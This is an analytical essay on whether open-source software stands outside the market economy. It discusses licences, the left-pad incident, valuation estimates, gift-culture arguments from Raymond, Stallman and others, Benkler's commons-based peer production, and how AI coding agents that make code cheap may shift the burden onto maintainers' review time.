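# Open-source software and the market economy as AI makes code cheap

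## What open-source software is, and four ways it could be outside the market

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its source code. The Firefox browser, the Python programming language and the Linux operating system are well-known examples. Most open-source software is less visible and consists of parts that programmers build into other programs, including ones that companies sell. People have long disputed whether open-source software is an exception to the market economy. Some see it as a gift made for its own sake, others as a third way of organising production beside firms and markets, and others as work that depends on wages and customers like any other.

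### Source code and licences

Source code is the list of instructions that programmers write in a language people can read. A computer often runs a translated version that is very hard to read or alter. Weber (2000), in *The Political Economy of Open Source Software*, compares source code to the recipe for Coca-Cola. A customer can buy the drink without learning how to make it, and a company that keeps the recipe secret can go on charging for the bottle. Most software firms have likewise kept their source code secret.

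Open-source software is published with its source code and a licence that states what others may do with it. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) of the Open Source Initiative sets the conditions for such a licence. The source code must be available, and people must be free to sell the software, give it away, and make and distribute modified versions. The licence may not exclude any group of people or any field of activity, including business, so a program that is free only for non-commercial use does not qualify. "Free software" is the older name for much the same thing and emphasises users' freedom. The GNU Project, which the programmer Richard Stallman began in 1984 to build a free operating system, lists four freedoms: to run a program, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions.

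A permissive licence sets few conditions, so a company may take the code, change it and sell the result as a closed product. Stallman's *The GNU Project* describes how this happened to the X Window System, a graphics program that MIT released on permissive terms. Computer makers added it to their own systems without the source code, and most of its users ended up with a version they could not change. A copyleft licence prevents this. As the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, the author keeps the copyright and lets others copy and modify the program, provided that anyone who distributes it, changed or not, does so on the same terms. The author needs the copyright to enforce this condition.

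### A package of eleven lines

In March 2014 the programmer Azer Koçulu published left-pad on npm, the registry from which most JavaScript programmers download packages. Left-pad, which is eleven lines of JavaScript in its best-known version, adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length, so that 17 can become 00017. A package is published, reusable code that other programs import, and the packages a program needs are its dependencies.

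Even a package as small as left-pad has a division of labour. Its registry record, npm's *left-pad* (2014), names Koçulu as the author and lists the licences, all permissive. It also lists maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review changes, fix faults and publish releases. A contributor is anyone who sends a project code, bug reports or documentation, whether or not they have authority over it. Contributors usually propose changes to the code through a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Left-pad's documentation refers readers to pull request 28 for what happens when someone tries to pad with more than one character at a time.

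On 22 March 2016 Koçulu withdrew left-pad and his 272 other packages from the registry, after npm gave one of his package names to the messaging company Kik. Within minutes other people's software began to fail, with hundreds of failures a minute. Few of those affected had chosen left-pad. According to a news report shared by the newsletter JavaScript Weekly, most of its 2.5 million installations in the previous month came through a package for numbering lines of text. Babel, a tool that translates new JavaScript into a form older browsers can run, depended on that package, and thousands of projects relied on Babel.

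The licence allowed others to publish Koçulu's code even after he removed his own copy, because he could not withdraw the permission he had given. Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical package under the same name. Some programs required the old version number, so npm restored that version from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours. The package now carries a notice that programmers should use a function built into JavaScript instead.

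### Why theory predicts too little of it

A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Street lighting is the usual example. Left-pad also fits the definition, since one more download takes nothing from earlier users and the licence allows anyone to use it. Closed commercial software has only the first property, because the seller can refuse a copy to people who do not pay.

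A public good can be worth producing for a group but not for any one member. Suppose a program costs *c* to write and each of *n* users would gain *b* from having it. The program is worth writing if *nb* is greater than *c*, but a self-interested user will write it only if *b* alone is greater than *c*. If a program costs $5,000 and is worth $50 to each of 1,000 people, they would gain $50,000 together, but anyone who wrote it alone would be $4,950 worse off. Each person does better to wait for someone else to write it, which economists call free riding, and if everyone waits, the program never gets written. Governments can get around the problem by paying for the good out of taxes, or by granting copyrights and patents, which let a producer exclude people who do not pay. Open-source authors could use copyright to exclude non-payers but give up that option.

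Weber argues that Linux ought to be an especially bad case. An operating system is far too large for one person to write, so each contributor's work is useful only if many others contribute too, and they all have the same reason to hold back. He cites the sociologists Marc Smith and Peter Kollock, who called Linux "the impossible public good". Many people contribute anyway. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in a single release of the Linux kernel, the core of the system.

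The theory does allow for some free software. Left-pad, for example, took so little work that the first person who needed it had reason enough to write it, and publishing it afterwards took almost no effort. It is harder to explain why people write large programs for free and maintain them for years after the first release, since a maintainer's time is limited even though the program can be copied without limit.

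### Four senses of "outside the market"

The economist Tyler Cowen, in a column that Advisor Perspectives republished, wrote that open-source software may be "the greatest 'public good' the market economy has ever produced". Anyone who thinks of open source as standing outside the market will find that a contradiction. It need not be one, because "outside the market" can mean at least four things:

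1. The product has no price.
2. Its makers are not moved by the prospect of a sale, either of the software or of something that goes with it.
3. Nobody pays its makers for making it.
4. Its production does not depend on market income or demand.

Sense 1 needs a qualification because no open-source licence forbids charging for copies, and the GNU Project's *Selling Free Software* encourages distributors to charge as much as they can. But every buyer may make copies and give them away, so a seller can rarely keep the price far above the cost of supplying a copy.

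A product can have no price and still be made for the sake of a sale. In the 1960s, Weber recounts, computer makers commonly gave away mainframe software, including its source code, because better software sold more machines. Such software was outside the market in sense 1 but not in sense 2. IBM began charging for software separately only after the US government brought an antitrust suit against it in 1969. The reverse was true of the text editor Emacs, which Stallman sold on tape but had not written for that purpose. He had left his job at MIT because he thought closed software was wrong, and he wrote Emacs as part of a system that would let programmers share again. In 1985 many people who wanted Emacs had no internet connection, so he mailed it to them on tape for $150.

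Linux shows the difference between sense 1 and sense 3. Anyone may download the kernel free of charge, but companies pay many of the people who write it. Oracle's *Chart topping contributions to Linux kernel* reports that Oracle is consistently among the five largest contributors to the kernel, excluding code for particular processors and devices.

Senses 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse, and they come apart in both directions. Stallman had no employer while he wrote Emacs, so sense 3 holds. Yet he had to live, and he did so first on the tapes and then by teaching people to use his programs and adapting them to new machines for customers. Without those customers he would have had less time for free software, or none, and so sense 4 fails. The Apache web server is the opposite case. Korkmaz et al. (2024) trace it to work at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which federal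 and state money supported. Its first makers drew salaries, but the salaries did not come from customers. (Taxes do come out of a market economy in the end. Sense 4 concerns whether the work would stop if nobody bought anything connected with it.)

A project can also move from one of these senses to another over time. Babel's author, Sebastian McKenzie, was a bored high-school student when he started it, and by the time left-pad disappeared he worked for Facebook, which had built Babel into its tools for making mobile apps.

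Hardly anyone disputes sense 1, but people disagree about the other three, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. For example, a survey showing that most contributors receive no wage for their work would support sense 3 but leave sense 4 open, since the same people might be writing code to attract an employer.

### What it is worth

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. For open source, the price is normally zero and nobody records the quantity. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou proposed another method in a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*. Their main estimate, $8.8 trillion, now appears in most discussions of the subject.

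In place of a price, they used the cost of writing each package again. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, they counted the lines of code, estimated how many hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied those hours by wages from global data. To measure quantity, they combined two sources, according to Hoffmann (2025) in *Public property as an economic factor*. One records the open-source packages inside the software that companies produce, and the other records the packages that companies' websites use.

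These ingredients give two totals. The supply-side value, about $4.15 billion, is the cost of writing every widely used package once. The demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is the cost if every company had to write for itself each package it uses. If package *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* to write and *n<sub>i</sub>* companies use it, the first total is the sum of all the *c<sub>i</sub>* and the second is the sum of all the *c<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>*. A package that costs $1,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1,000 to the first total and $2 million to the second. The second total is about 2,100 times the first, so the average package, weighted by cost, has about 2,100 corporate users. Both totals are rough estimates, and under different assumptions the supply-side value ranges from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion and the demand-side value from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

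The larger figure is therefore an estimate of the duplicated labour that companies avoid, and it equals the value to users only if each of them would otherwise rewrite everything alone. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if open source vanished, someone would write each package once and sell it to the rest. Under that assumption, which the working paper tests in an appendix, the value drops to $177 million. Whitacre concludes that companies would then spend almost nothing extra, whereas the working paper's main result is that they would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

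Whitacre is right about the thought experiment, and $8.8 trillion is a poor guide to what companies would pay. But $177 million seems too low. It is less than a twentieth of what the same paper says it would cost to write the code once, so sellers who took in only that much would not recover their costs unless they could collect it year after year. A seller with no competitor could also charge much more than cost. The amount companies would pay is probably somewhere between the two figures.

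The $8.8 trillion total also leaves out operating systems, including Linux, according to The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the paper. The report adds that about 3,000 developers, 5 percent of those in the data, account for 96 percent of the demand-side value. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that counting lines of code ignores maintenance and all the work that is not programming.

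That last omission matters more now that AI systems can write code cheaply. If the cost of writing fell by nine-tenths, the same formula would give $880 billion instead of $8.8 trillion, even though companies would be running the same software. In the arithmetic of public goods, *c* would fall, and many more programs would be worth writing for a single user. Free riding would do less harm, but programmers would also have less reason to share. A programmer who needs what left-pad does can have a machine write it in seconds without knowing that the package exists.

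Somebody still has to maintain Linux, and whether people keep doing that kind of work depends on which of the four senses applies to them. A maintainer who does it for its own sake may not mind much if strangers stop visiting the project, but one who finds paying clients among those strangers could lose their livelihood.

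## The view that free software is a gift

People who place open source outside the market usually describe it as a gift. The best-known statements of this view come from two programmers. Richard Stallman argued in the 1980s that programmers should share their work, and Eric Raymond tried in the 1990s to explain why so many of them do.

### Raymond's gift culture

*Homesteading the Noosphere* (Raymond, 1998) starts from a mismatch between open-source licences and the behaviour of hackers, his term for enthusiastic programmers. The licences let anyone publish a rival version of a project, called a fork. Yet forks of major projects were rare, and people who made one felt obliged to justify it in public. Programmers also frowned on circulating changes without the maintainers' agreement, and they never removed a person's name from a project's credits without permission.

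These customs reminded him of the philosopher John Locke's rules of land ownership. A settler can clear unowned ground, receive the title from the previous owner, or take over an abandoned plot. A programmer can likewise start a project, inherit one from its maintainer, or adopt an abandoned one after giving public notice. But people defend property only when it yields enough to be worth the trouble. He points out that the !Kung San of the Kalahari own water holes but not hunting grounds, because the return from hunting is unpredictable.

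Raymond then asked what an owner gains from an open-source project. The gain cannot just be use of the program, because a fork leaves everyone's copy intact. He ruled out power because nobody can coerce people over a network connection. Money seemed unlikely too, since good code only occasionally brought its author a job or a consulting contract. That left reputation among other programmers, which would explain the customs. A fork splits the credit for earlier work, a faulty unofficial change makes the maintainers look careless, and deleting someone's name takes away their credit altogether.

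He turned to anthropology to explain why reputation matters so much. In the section that later editions call *The Hacker Milieu as Gift Culture*, he describes command and exchange as ways of coping with scarcity. Under command, one authority hands out scarce goods and people gain status from the power to coerce, while under exchange people trade and gain status from what they control. A gift culture arises where people already have what they need to live. Orders and trade then have little influence over them, and they compete for status by giving things away. His examples are millionaires' philanthropy and the potlatch, a feast at which a Kwakiutl chief on the Pacific coast of North America gave away his wealth. He argues that because programmers have plenty of disk space, network capacity and computing power, they can compete only for their peers' good opinion.

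Raymond's argument that these customs show programmers seek reputation is plausible, but it depends on his own observation of programmers over twenty years, and an ordinary sense of fairness might also explain why nobody deletes a contributor's name. His argument that abundance leads to giving is weaker, because a programmer with plenty of disk space and a fast computer may still be short of money. The theory requires programmers to have secure livelihoods, which Raymond took for granted.

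### Stallman's case for freedom

In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) gives reasons for sharing software that have little to do with status. He appeals to the Golden Rule, which he says requires him to share a program he likes with other people who like it. He calls sharing programs "the fundamental act of friendship among programmers". The usual software licence forbids this, so a buyer has to choose between helping a friend and obeying the law.

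He adds an economic argument in *Why Software Should Be Free*, which compares software licences to toll booths. Suppose a program already exists, and 600 people would each get $50 of benefit from it while another 400 would each get $10. If the owner charges $20, the first group pays $12,000, which moves money from users to the owner without making society richer or poorer. The second group goes without the program and loses $4,000 of benefit. Almost all of that is a loss to society, since extra copies cost almost nothing to make.

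This works only if the program would exist without the fee. Stallman accepts that less software would appear at first if nobody could restrict copying. He thinks that people would still write a lot because programming is fun, and that society could fund the rest in other ways, such as a tax on computers.

The GNU Project does not object to earning money or selling copies. It considers a program free only if users have the four freedoms, whatever the program's price. Stallman sees nothing wrong with wanting pay for work, and in the manifesto he asks for donations so that he can hire programmers. He explained in a later footnote that when he wrote that he would give GNU away, he meant that nobody would have to pay for permission to use it.

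The manifesto also describes how, for more than ten years, some of the world's best programmers worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab for much less than they could have earned elsewhere. Most of them left when someone offered them a lot of money for equally interesting work. Stallman concludes that people will program for reasons other than riches, but will come to expect riches if offered them. His account supports the claim that programmers do not need high pay, but it also suggests that a gift economy has trouble keeping them when a market competes for them.

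### Recipients and customers

Later writers have used the idea of a gift mainly to settle what maintainers and users owe each other. David Heinemeier Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a widely used set of ready-made parts for building websites. In *The open source gift exchange*, he complains of "vendoritis", his word for treating a maintainer as a company that has sold you something. He argues that someone who receives a gift may accept or refuse it but has no claim to customer service. In *Open source is neither a community nor a democracy*, Hansson (2024) adds that users have no right to vote on the project's direction either.

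Hansson applies the same rule to givers, who should not expect any particular return. He described his own experience in *Open source beyond the market* (2019), a conference speech published on his company's blog, Signal v. Noise. When he began Rails in 2003, he was a student earning $25 an hour from the firm he now co-owns, and he spent many unbilled hours on Rails. He says he was not trying to impress his employer or advance his career. Companies later built businesses worth billions of dollars on Rails, and he does not think they owe him anything.

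Hansson and Stallman disagree about whether a gift may come with conditions. In the speech, Hansson compares Stallman to Bill Gates, arguing that both men feared freeloaders: for Gates, people who would use software without paying, and for Stallman, people who would improve it without sharing the improvements. Hansson prefers the permissive MIT licence, which he regards as a gift without conditions. Copyleft does attach a condition to the gift, but the comparison with Gates is unfair because the condition does not apply to people who change a program only for their own use.

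After a security flaw in an open-source Java library caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021, many people concluded that companies should pay the volunteers they depend on. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, replied in *The Gift of It's Your Problem Now* (2021) that nobody can pay for a gift. Pennarun argued that handing a friend $100 and asking for a present worth $100 more than usual insults the friend and turns the gift into an awkward purchase. On this view, a user who needs guaranteed repairs within a day should hire a company, because gifts do not come with guarantees.

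Part of this is true by definition, since work that someone has bought is no longer a gift. That doesn't show that the work gets worse, which would take evidence about motivation. Pennarun also accepts a role for money. Companies give money to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux, and programmers give code, but neither gift is payment for the other. If one stopped, the other might too.

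The most recent statement of this view is *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (2026) by Chad Whitacre, the critic of the $8.8 trillion estimate. He was responding to a group of economists who had argued that coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps, would kill open source by cutting maintainers off from customers. Whitacre answers that the economists have confused open source with one way of subsidising it. He accepts that a company selling products alongside a free project may lose those sales, but says open source itself is "a gift community and not a market economy". He has a stake in the question because he is involved in two schemes that raise money for maintainers, the Open Source Pledge and the Open Source Endowment, and he clearly thinks a gift community needs money from somewhere.

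### Economic predictions that open source seems to defy

Supporters of the gift view can also point to several things that an economics student might predict about open source and get wrong:

- Free riding should keep public goods scarce, but programmers publish a great many packages.
- Prices should help buyers tell good products from bad, but an excellent database and a package that hides malicious code may both cost nothing.
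- Users should exhaust a shared resource, but the stock of open-source code keeps growing.
- Self-interested people should not spend their evenings answering strangers' bug reports.
- Rising demand should raise the price and attract new suppliers, but a package can gain millions of users and still have one maintainer.
- Specialised firms that accept liability should build critical infrastructure, but hobbyists maintain some of it.
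- Companies should keep useful code from their competitors, but large technology firms publish code that their rivals use.

Two of these, starting with the price, are less puzzling than they look. Every buyer may pass on copies, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of making one more, which Stallman puts at almost nothing. Economists should therefore expect a zero price once the author allows copying, and they can't infer from it why the author wrote the program. Users can't judge quality by a zero price either, so they have to rely on reputation and download counts.

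The prediction about shared resources comes from the "tragedy of the commons". If a village shares a pasture, each farmer gains all the milk from an extra cow while everyone bears the loss of grass, so the farmers add cows until the pasture is bare. But downloading a program does not use it up. In his speech, Hansson gives the example of Rails, which people had downloaded some 170 million times from its main registry. The theory does not predict that users will exhaust the code, so the growing stock of code does not refute it.

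A maintainer's time can run out, although Hansson thinks people exaggerate this danger. He says they always cite OpenSSL, an encryption library that had too little support until its troubles became public and help quickly arrived. But help that comes only after a crisis is poor evidence that maintainers' time is safe from overuse.

It is still unclear why people write and maintain the code. Status, duty and pleasure are all possible reasons, and surveys of contributors are a better way to choose between them than a list of failed predictions.

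### Whether it is really a gift

Critics object that a programmer who gives away code and receives prestige has made an exchange. In *Gift economies in the development of open source software*, a response to Raymond, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn calls the prestige "symbolic capital", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for standing that a person can sometimes turn into material gain. Zeitlyn notes that a programmer can win consulting work because clients can inspect the code, which is better evidence than a reference from a friend.

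Raymond replies that such gains are too rare to explain most contributions. Prestige may also be a reward, but earning it differs from selling something. The people who use a program need not be the ones who admire its author, nobody agrees on an amount beforehand, and an author who receives no admiration cannot sue for it. The objection does succeed against programmers who publish code to get hired, since their motive is to sell their labour.

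Anthropologists raise a different difficulty, with the word "gift" itself. Following Marcel Mauss's essay on gifts from the 1920s, Zeitlyn holds that no gift is free, because accepting one creates an obligation to give something back. On this account, a programmer who publishes code places its users under an obligation, which they can meet with code of their own. Raymond sometimes writes this way too. In the preface to his essay collection, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he calls the essays "my return gift" to the programmers who had taught him.

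Most users of open source, however, do not know who wrote it and feel no debt. They can decline to use a program without offending anyone. Elder-Vass (2014), in *Commerce, Community and Digital Gifts*, counts web pages, photographs and advice on forums as gifts even though people offer them to anyone without asking for a return. The programmer Martin Sústrik, who had criticised Raymond's use of the term "gift culture", later conceded that writers apply it to everything from ceremonial exchange to almsgiving. But he thinks a term that broad is almost useless (Sústrik, 2017, *Gift vs. Reputation in OSS*).

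Sústrik argues that reputation works as a reward in a small group where people know each other, but nobody can keep track of millions of contributors. People then fall back on the ordinary expectations about gifts, and both sides end up disappointed. A maintainer publishes a program and gets complaints and requests in return. A user offers an improvement, but the maintainer rejects it because someone would have to look after the code for years. Each thinks the other has rejected a gift. Sústrik suspects that many projects respond by trusting only a small circle of proven contributors, though he calls this speculation.

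Zeitlyn proposes the family as a better model. Close relatives help each other without keeping track of who owes what, but they may charge strangers for the same help. Similarly, a programmer may write free code with long-standing collaborators and bill a company for advice. The model fits a project's core contributors better than it fits the millions of people who download the software, for whom almsgiving is probably the closer comparison.

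### Which sense of "outside the market" survives

The evidence for the gift view is strongest for sense 2, that makers are not motivated by the prospect of a sale. Stallman gave up his job over a principle, and Hansson worked unbilled hours on something he enjoyed. Both are unusual people describing their own motives, so their accounts show that such giving exists but not how common it is. Even Hansson's motives are mixed, since *The open source gift exchange* names him and his company as the first to benefit from most of his code.

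The argument adds nothing to sense 1, the absence of a price, which Stallman considers irrelevant. It does not establish sense 3 either, because Stallman wanted to hire programmers and Whitacre wants companies to fund them.

Sense 4, that production does not depend on market income or demand, conflicts with the theory's own premises. If people give because they already have enough, their giving depends on what supports them, which for most programmers is a job. Hansson admits that he might feel differently if he were "a starving open source artist". In *Ideal open source*, Batchelder (2022) responds to another of Hansson's essays and says he does not feel all the freedom it describes.

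### What follows if code is cheap

Different motives for the gift view lead to different expectations about AI. Stallman's duty to share does not depend on how long a program took to write, so someone who accepts it should share generated code too. But AI weakens his economic argument. If a person who would get $10 of benefit from a closed program can have an agent write a substitute for $1, the owner's fee leaves that person $1 worse off instead of $10.

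Whitacre expects people to give more, because agents let skilled programmers make contributions they never had time for. His main example is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built with AI and released under the MIT licence. Within about three months it was the fourteenth most popular project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Steinberger was moving it to a foundation instead of commercialising it. Whitacre acknowledges that agents also produce many poor pull requests, but he expects new tools to reduce the problem fairly soon.

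In *What happens to a gift economy when the gift gets cheap?*, the programmer Dave Paola (2026) reasons from Raymond's theory that a gift earns status only if it was hard to produce. Copies of software have been free for decades, so programmers must have earned their status through the skill and hours that went into the original. Paola can now generate in an afternoon a library that would once have taken a week, so he expects status to move to people who can tell which of ten generated programs is any good, or who promise to keep one working next year.

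Raymond's rules of prestige partly support this. In *How Fine a Gift?* he reports that programmers give more credit for sustained dull work, such as fixing bugs and writing documentation, than for easy, enjoyable projects. In *Gift Outcompetes Exchange* he suggests that a gift culture may be the best way to check creative work as well as to produce it. But he also says that programmers admire work that many people use, however much effort it took. OpenClaw became famous although an AI wrote much of it, so code that takes little effort can still earn its author attention. Paola's prediction is more likely to hold for another library that does a familiar job than for a program nobody had thought of.

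When Raymond wrote, people who could write good software usually had good jobs, so abundant code and comfortable programmers went together. Paola also points out that AI could make code plentiful while programmers lose their incomes. He expects programmers would then give away less, because people who cannot pay the rent sell their work or do what an employer tells them. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not know whether it will happen.

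Stallman hoped for the opposite. He saw free software as a step towards a world in which people could live on ten hours of necessary work a week and program for fun the rest of the time. Both predictions follow from the idea that people give when they are secure, but differ over who will receive the gains from technology. A programmer who loses a job has more time to give away if they still have an income, but otherwise has to look for paid work.

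## The view that open source is a third way of organising production

Generosity may explain why people give code away, but it does not explain how thousands of separate contributions become a working operating system. In most industries, prices or managers determine who does which part of the work. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the law professor Yochai Benkler argued that open-source projects use a third way, which he called commons-based peer production. He meant large-scale work on shared resources that neither prices nor managers coordinate. The title refers to the Linux mascot and to the economist Ronald Coase, whose explanation of firms Benkler extended.

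### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s often described the economy as running itself through prices. If welders' wages rise in one town, welders move there without anyone planning it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase pointed out that workers inside a company change departments because a manager tells them to, not because prices changed. This raises the question of why so much production takes place under managers if prices can direct it.

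His answer was that using the market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm avoids many of these costs by replacing a series of contracts with a single one, in which an employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer cannot say in advance what work they will need. For example, a company that employs a programmer for a year does not have to negotiate a price for fixing each bug.

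Management has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows. A firm therefore stops growing when buying the next piece of work from outside would cost less than organising it inside. Benkler added a third option, in which people organise the work among themselves. He expects them to do so when it would cost less than using a market or a firm.

### Matching people to tasks

Organising work requires information about who is good at what. Markets reduce this information to a price and firms reduce it to a manager's instructions, and both lose some of it. Benkler gives the example of law firms, which pay new graduates much the same salary although the graduates differ widely in ability and motivation. The loss matters little when the job is pulling a lever all day, but more in programming, where one person may see at once what another would take a week to find. In peer production, individuals choose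 their own tasks, and they know most about their own skills, interests and free time.

When left-pad disappeared, Cameron Westland replaced it without a manager assigning him the job or a customer offering to pay. But npm, a company, had to finish the repair.

Benkler also describes a case from inside a firm, Xerox, whose repair technicians used to work from manuals that listed the faults its engineers had foreseen. The company then set up a system called Eureka, in which a technician who met an unlisted fault could ask all the others about it. Experienced technicians reviewed the suggested repairs, and contributors received credit by name but no extra pay. Xerox owned the results, so this was peer production without a commons. The case suggests that managers had been losing useful knowledge even about machines their own company had designed.

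Peer production's other advantage comes from its larger pool of people and programs. If a company owns a program and the person who could improve it most works for a competitor, the improvement will happen only if it is worth more than the cost of finding and hiring that person. Benkler illustrates the advantage by counting combinations of people and programs. If two programmers work at separate firms with one program each, there are two combinations. If both programs are open to both people, either or both people can work on either or both programs, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. With *a* people and *r* programs, there are (2<sup>*a*</sup> − 1)(2<sup>*r*</sup> − 1) combinations, so three people and three programs have 49 instead of the 3 possible at separate firms.

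Most of those combinations would be useless, so the count greatly overstates the gain. Benkler accepts that a bigger pool also brings more duplicated effort, more coordination work and more people who do harm through incompetence or malice. His argument requires only that a few of the extra combinations are very good and that there is some way of finding them.

This way of organising production also needs the material to be free to use. If a programmer had to negotiate with an owner before trying out an idea, the transaction costs would return and most ideas would not be worth the trouble. An open licence lets strangers start work without asking permission, whatever the author's motives for choosing it.

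### Three kinds of reward

To explain why anyone takes part, Benkler divides the rewards of an activity into money (*M*), enjoyment (*H*, for "hedonic") and social or psychological rewards such as standing and companionship (*SP*). A person may cook dinner for a wage, for the pleasure of cooking or for the company of guests. He writes the total reward as

*R* = *M<sub>s</sub>* + *H* + *SP<sub>p,jalt</sub>*

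The subscripts show what changes the value of each term. The first, *s*, is satiation, the rate at which extra money loses its appeal to someone who already has enough. The second, *p*, is the effect of payment on the social reward. It is positive for a professional athlete, whose high salary is a mark of respect, and negative for a dinner guest who leaves the host a cheque. The third, *jalt*, is the jealousy or altruism people feel when others make money from the same project.

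If *p* is zero or positive, people will prefer to be paid for an activity. If *p* is strongly negative and a person has enough money, payment can lower the total reward, an effect called crowding out. Benkler therefore expects unpaid projects to attract people who have finished their day's paid work, as well as young people with few expenses and a strong wish for recognition.

The formula is really a way of keeping accounts. Nobody can measure *SP* in dollars, so almost any behaviour fits if one assumes a large enough social reward. Benkler gets more out of a related condition, which compares the value of a contribution (*V*) with the cost of arranging to pay for it (*C<sub>m</sub>*) and the cost of arranging social rewards for it (*C<sub>sp</sub>*):

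*C<sub>m</sub>* > *V* > *C<sub>sp</sub>*

Suppose a correction to a program's documentation is worth $5. Drawing up a contract and paying an invoice would cost $20, so no firm would buy it. Adding a name to the list of credits costs ten cents, so a project can get the correction from anyone who would enjoy making it or would like the credit. This is Coase's reasoning applied to very small jobs, and it gives a reason why volunteers might do work that a market leaves undone.

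### Modularity, granularity and integration

Small contributions are useful only if they add up to something. Benkler sets three conditions for this:

- **Modularity:** the work must divide into parts that people can produce independently and at different times.
- **Granularity:** most of the parts must be small, measured by the time and effort each one takes.
- **Low integration cost:** it must be cheap to check the contributions and combine them into a working whole.

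He claims that these conditions limit peer production, not the total amount of work a project requires. Suppose a program takes 30,000 hours to write. Thirty people would have to give 1,000 hours each, about six months of full-time work, and few would do that without pay. If 30,000 people share the work, each gives one hour, and almost any motive is enough. Free riding then matters much less, because people who use the program without contributing do not slow down those who contribute. A project can succeed even if only a tiny share of its users contribute, as long as the number of contributors is large.

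Under these conditions, an operating system's drivers suit peer production better than its scheduler does, even though the scheduler may be much shorter than all the drivers together. A driver is the code that lets the system use a particular device, such as a webcam. Someone who owns the webcam can write and test the driver without knowing much about the rest of the system, and a faulty driver mostly harms people with the same webcam. The scheduler decides which running program gets the processor next, so it affects every program on every machine. A change that makes video smoother might slow down a database, and a maintainer can't tell whether it will by reading a few lines. Benkler similarly expects novels to resist peer production because readers want the parts to fit together closely.

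Integration is the hardest condition to meet, and projects have met it in different ways. NASA asked volunteers to mark craters on photographs of Mars and had software average the marks, so that one careless person made little difference. On the technology news site Slashdot, users rated comments and other users rated the raters. Code changes cannot be averaged into a working program, so Linux relies on a hierarchy of maintainers to review them.

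The hierarchy in an open-source project differs from a firm's because a maintainer can refuse volunteers' work but cannot order them to do any. Contributors who dislike a maintainer's decisions can also take the code and start a fork, which employees cannot normally do with their employer's product.

### When contributions cost almost nothing

Benkler was writing long before coding agents, but his theory has a clear implication for them. Suppose a project's maintainers have *T* hours a week for checking proposals, each check takes *i* hours, and a share *q* of the proposals is good enough to accept. Once more proposals arrive than the maintainers can check, the number they accept is

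*qT* / *i*

The cost of writing a proposal does not appear in this expression. When that cost falls towards nothing, integration becomes the whole constraint.

Making contributions easier to produce can even reduce how much a project gets done. Suppose maintainers have ten hours a week and each check takes half an hour, so they can check 20 proposals. At first 15 arrive each week, and the maintainers accept the 12 good ones. Once contributors use agents, 60 arrive, of which 24 are good. The maintainers can still check only 20, and if they cannot tell in advance which are promising, they will accept about 8, a third fewer than before, even though twice as many good proposals arrived.

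The share of good proposals is likely to fall because effort used to filter them. People who spent a weekend on a change usually understood the program, and those who did not care much never sent one. Agents also undermine Benkler's second condition, granularity, which he measures by the contributor's effort. A 5,000-line change that someone generates in five minutes is a small contribution by that measure, even though it is a very large one for the person who has to read it.

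Benkler assumed that integration would take so little effort that volunteers would do it for little return. Where they did not, he expected it to be done by public bodies or by firms that earn their money in some other way. He advised against rewarding the integrator with ownership of the result, because contributors would then feel they were working for someone else's profit. He also expected automation and shared review to steadily reduce the remaining work. This approach was reasonable while the effort of writing code limited how much of it was submitted, but it leaves maintainers with a job that pays little by design and can grow without their consent.

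The comparison he took from Coase can hide this because it adds up everyone's costs. If an agent saves a contributor ten hours but takes two hours of a maintainer's time, the total falls by eight hours and peer production looks more efficient, even though the maintainer has two more hours of work and may stop.

Recent writers have reached a similar conclusion. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats reviewers' time as a finite shared resource and observes that contributors who send unchecked code leave the checking to reviewers. Williams (2026) applies Benkler's theory to science in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, and holds that every successful case of peer production has some process for rejecting bad contributions, which a flood of AI-generated material undermines. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the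 command line, call review "the bottleneck". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that programmers increasingly complain that changes take more effort to evaluate than to generate.

The prediction fails if checking code gets easier as quickly as writing it does. In the example, cutting each check from thirty minutes to six would let the maintainers look at all 60 proposals and accept all 24 good ones. Benkler's hope for automation may yet prove right. GitHub already offers an AI reviewer, which at first raised the output of human contributors, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

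Cheap code also weakens the argument about matching people to tasks. Benkler argues that peer production does well because human creativity is scarce and varies greatly from person to person. If an agent can fix most bugs about equally well for anyone who asks, it matters less who picks up the task. A large pool of strangers would then be useful mainly for noticing problems and judging solutions.

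### Who does the dull work

In *open source vs the invisible hand* (2026), the programmer Andrew Nesbitt objects that Benkler explains how people divide the work but not why anyone does the unglamorous parts. People may choose to write an interesting feature, but somebody also has to answer the same question repeatedly.

Benkler's article cites an earlier version of this objection by the software engineer Robert Glass, who compared open-source projects to Tom Sawyer persuading his friends to paint a fence. Glass predicted that volunteer operating systems would die out because too many of the necessary tasks were no fun. Benkler offers Distributed Proofreaders as evidence that volunteers will do dull work. Its members compared scanned pages of old books with the digital text, one page at a time, and got through thousands of pages a month.

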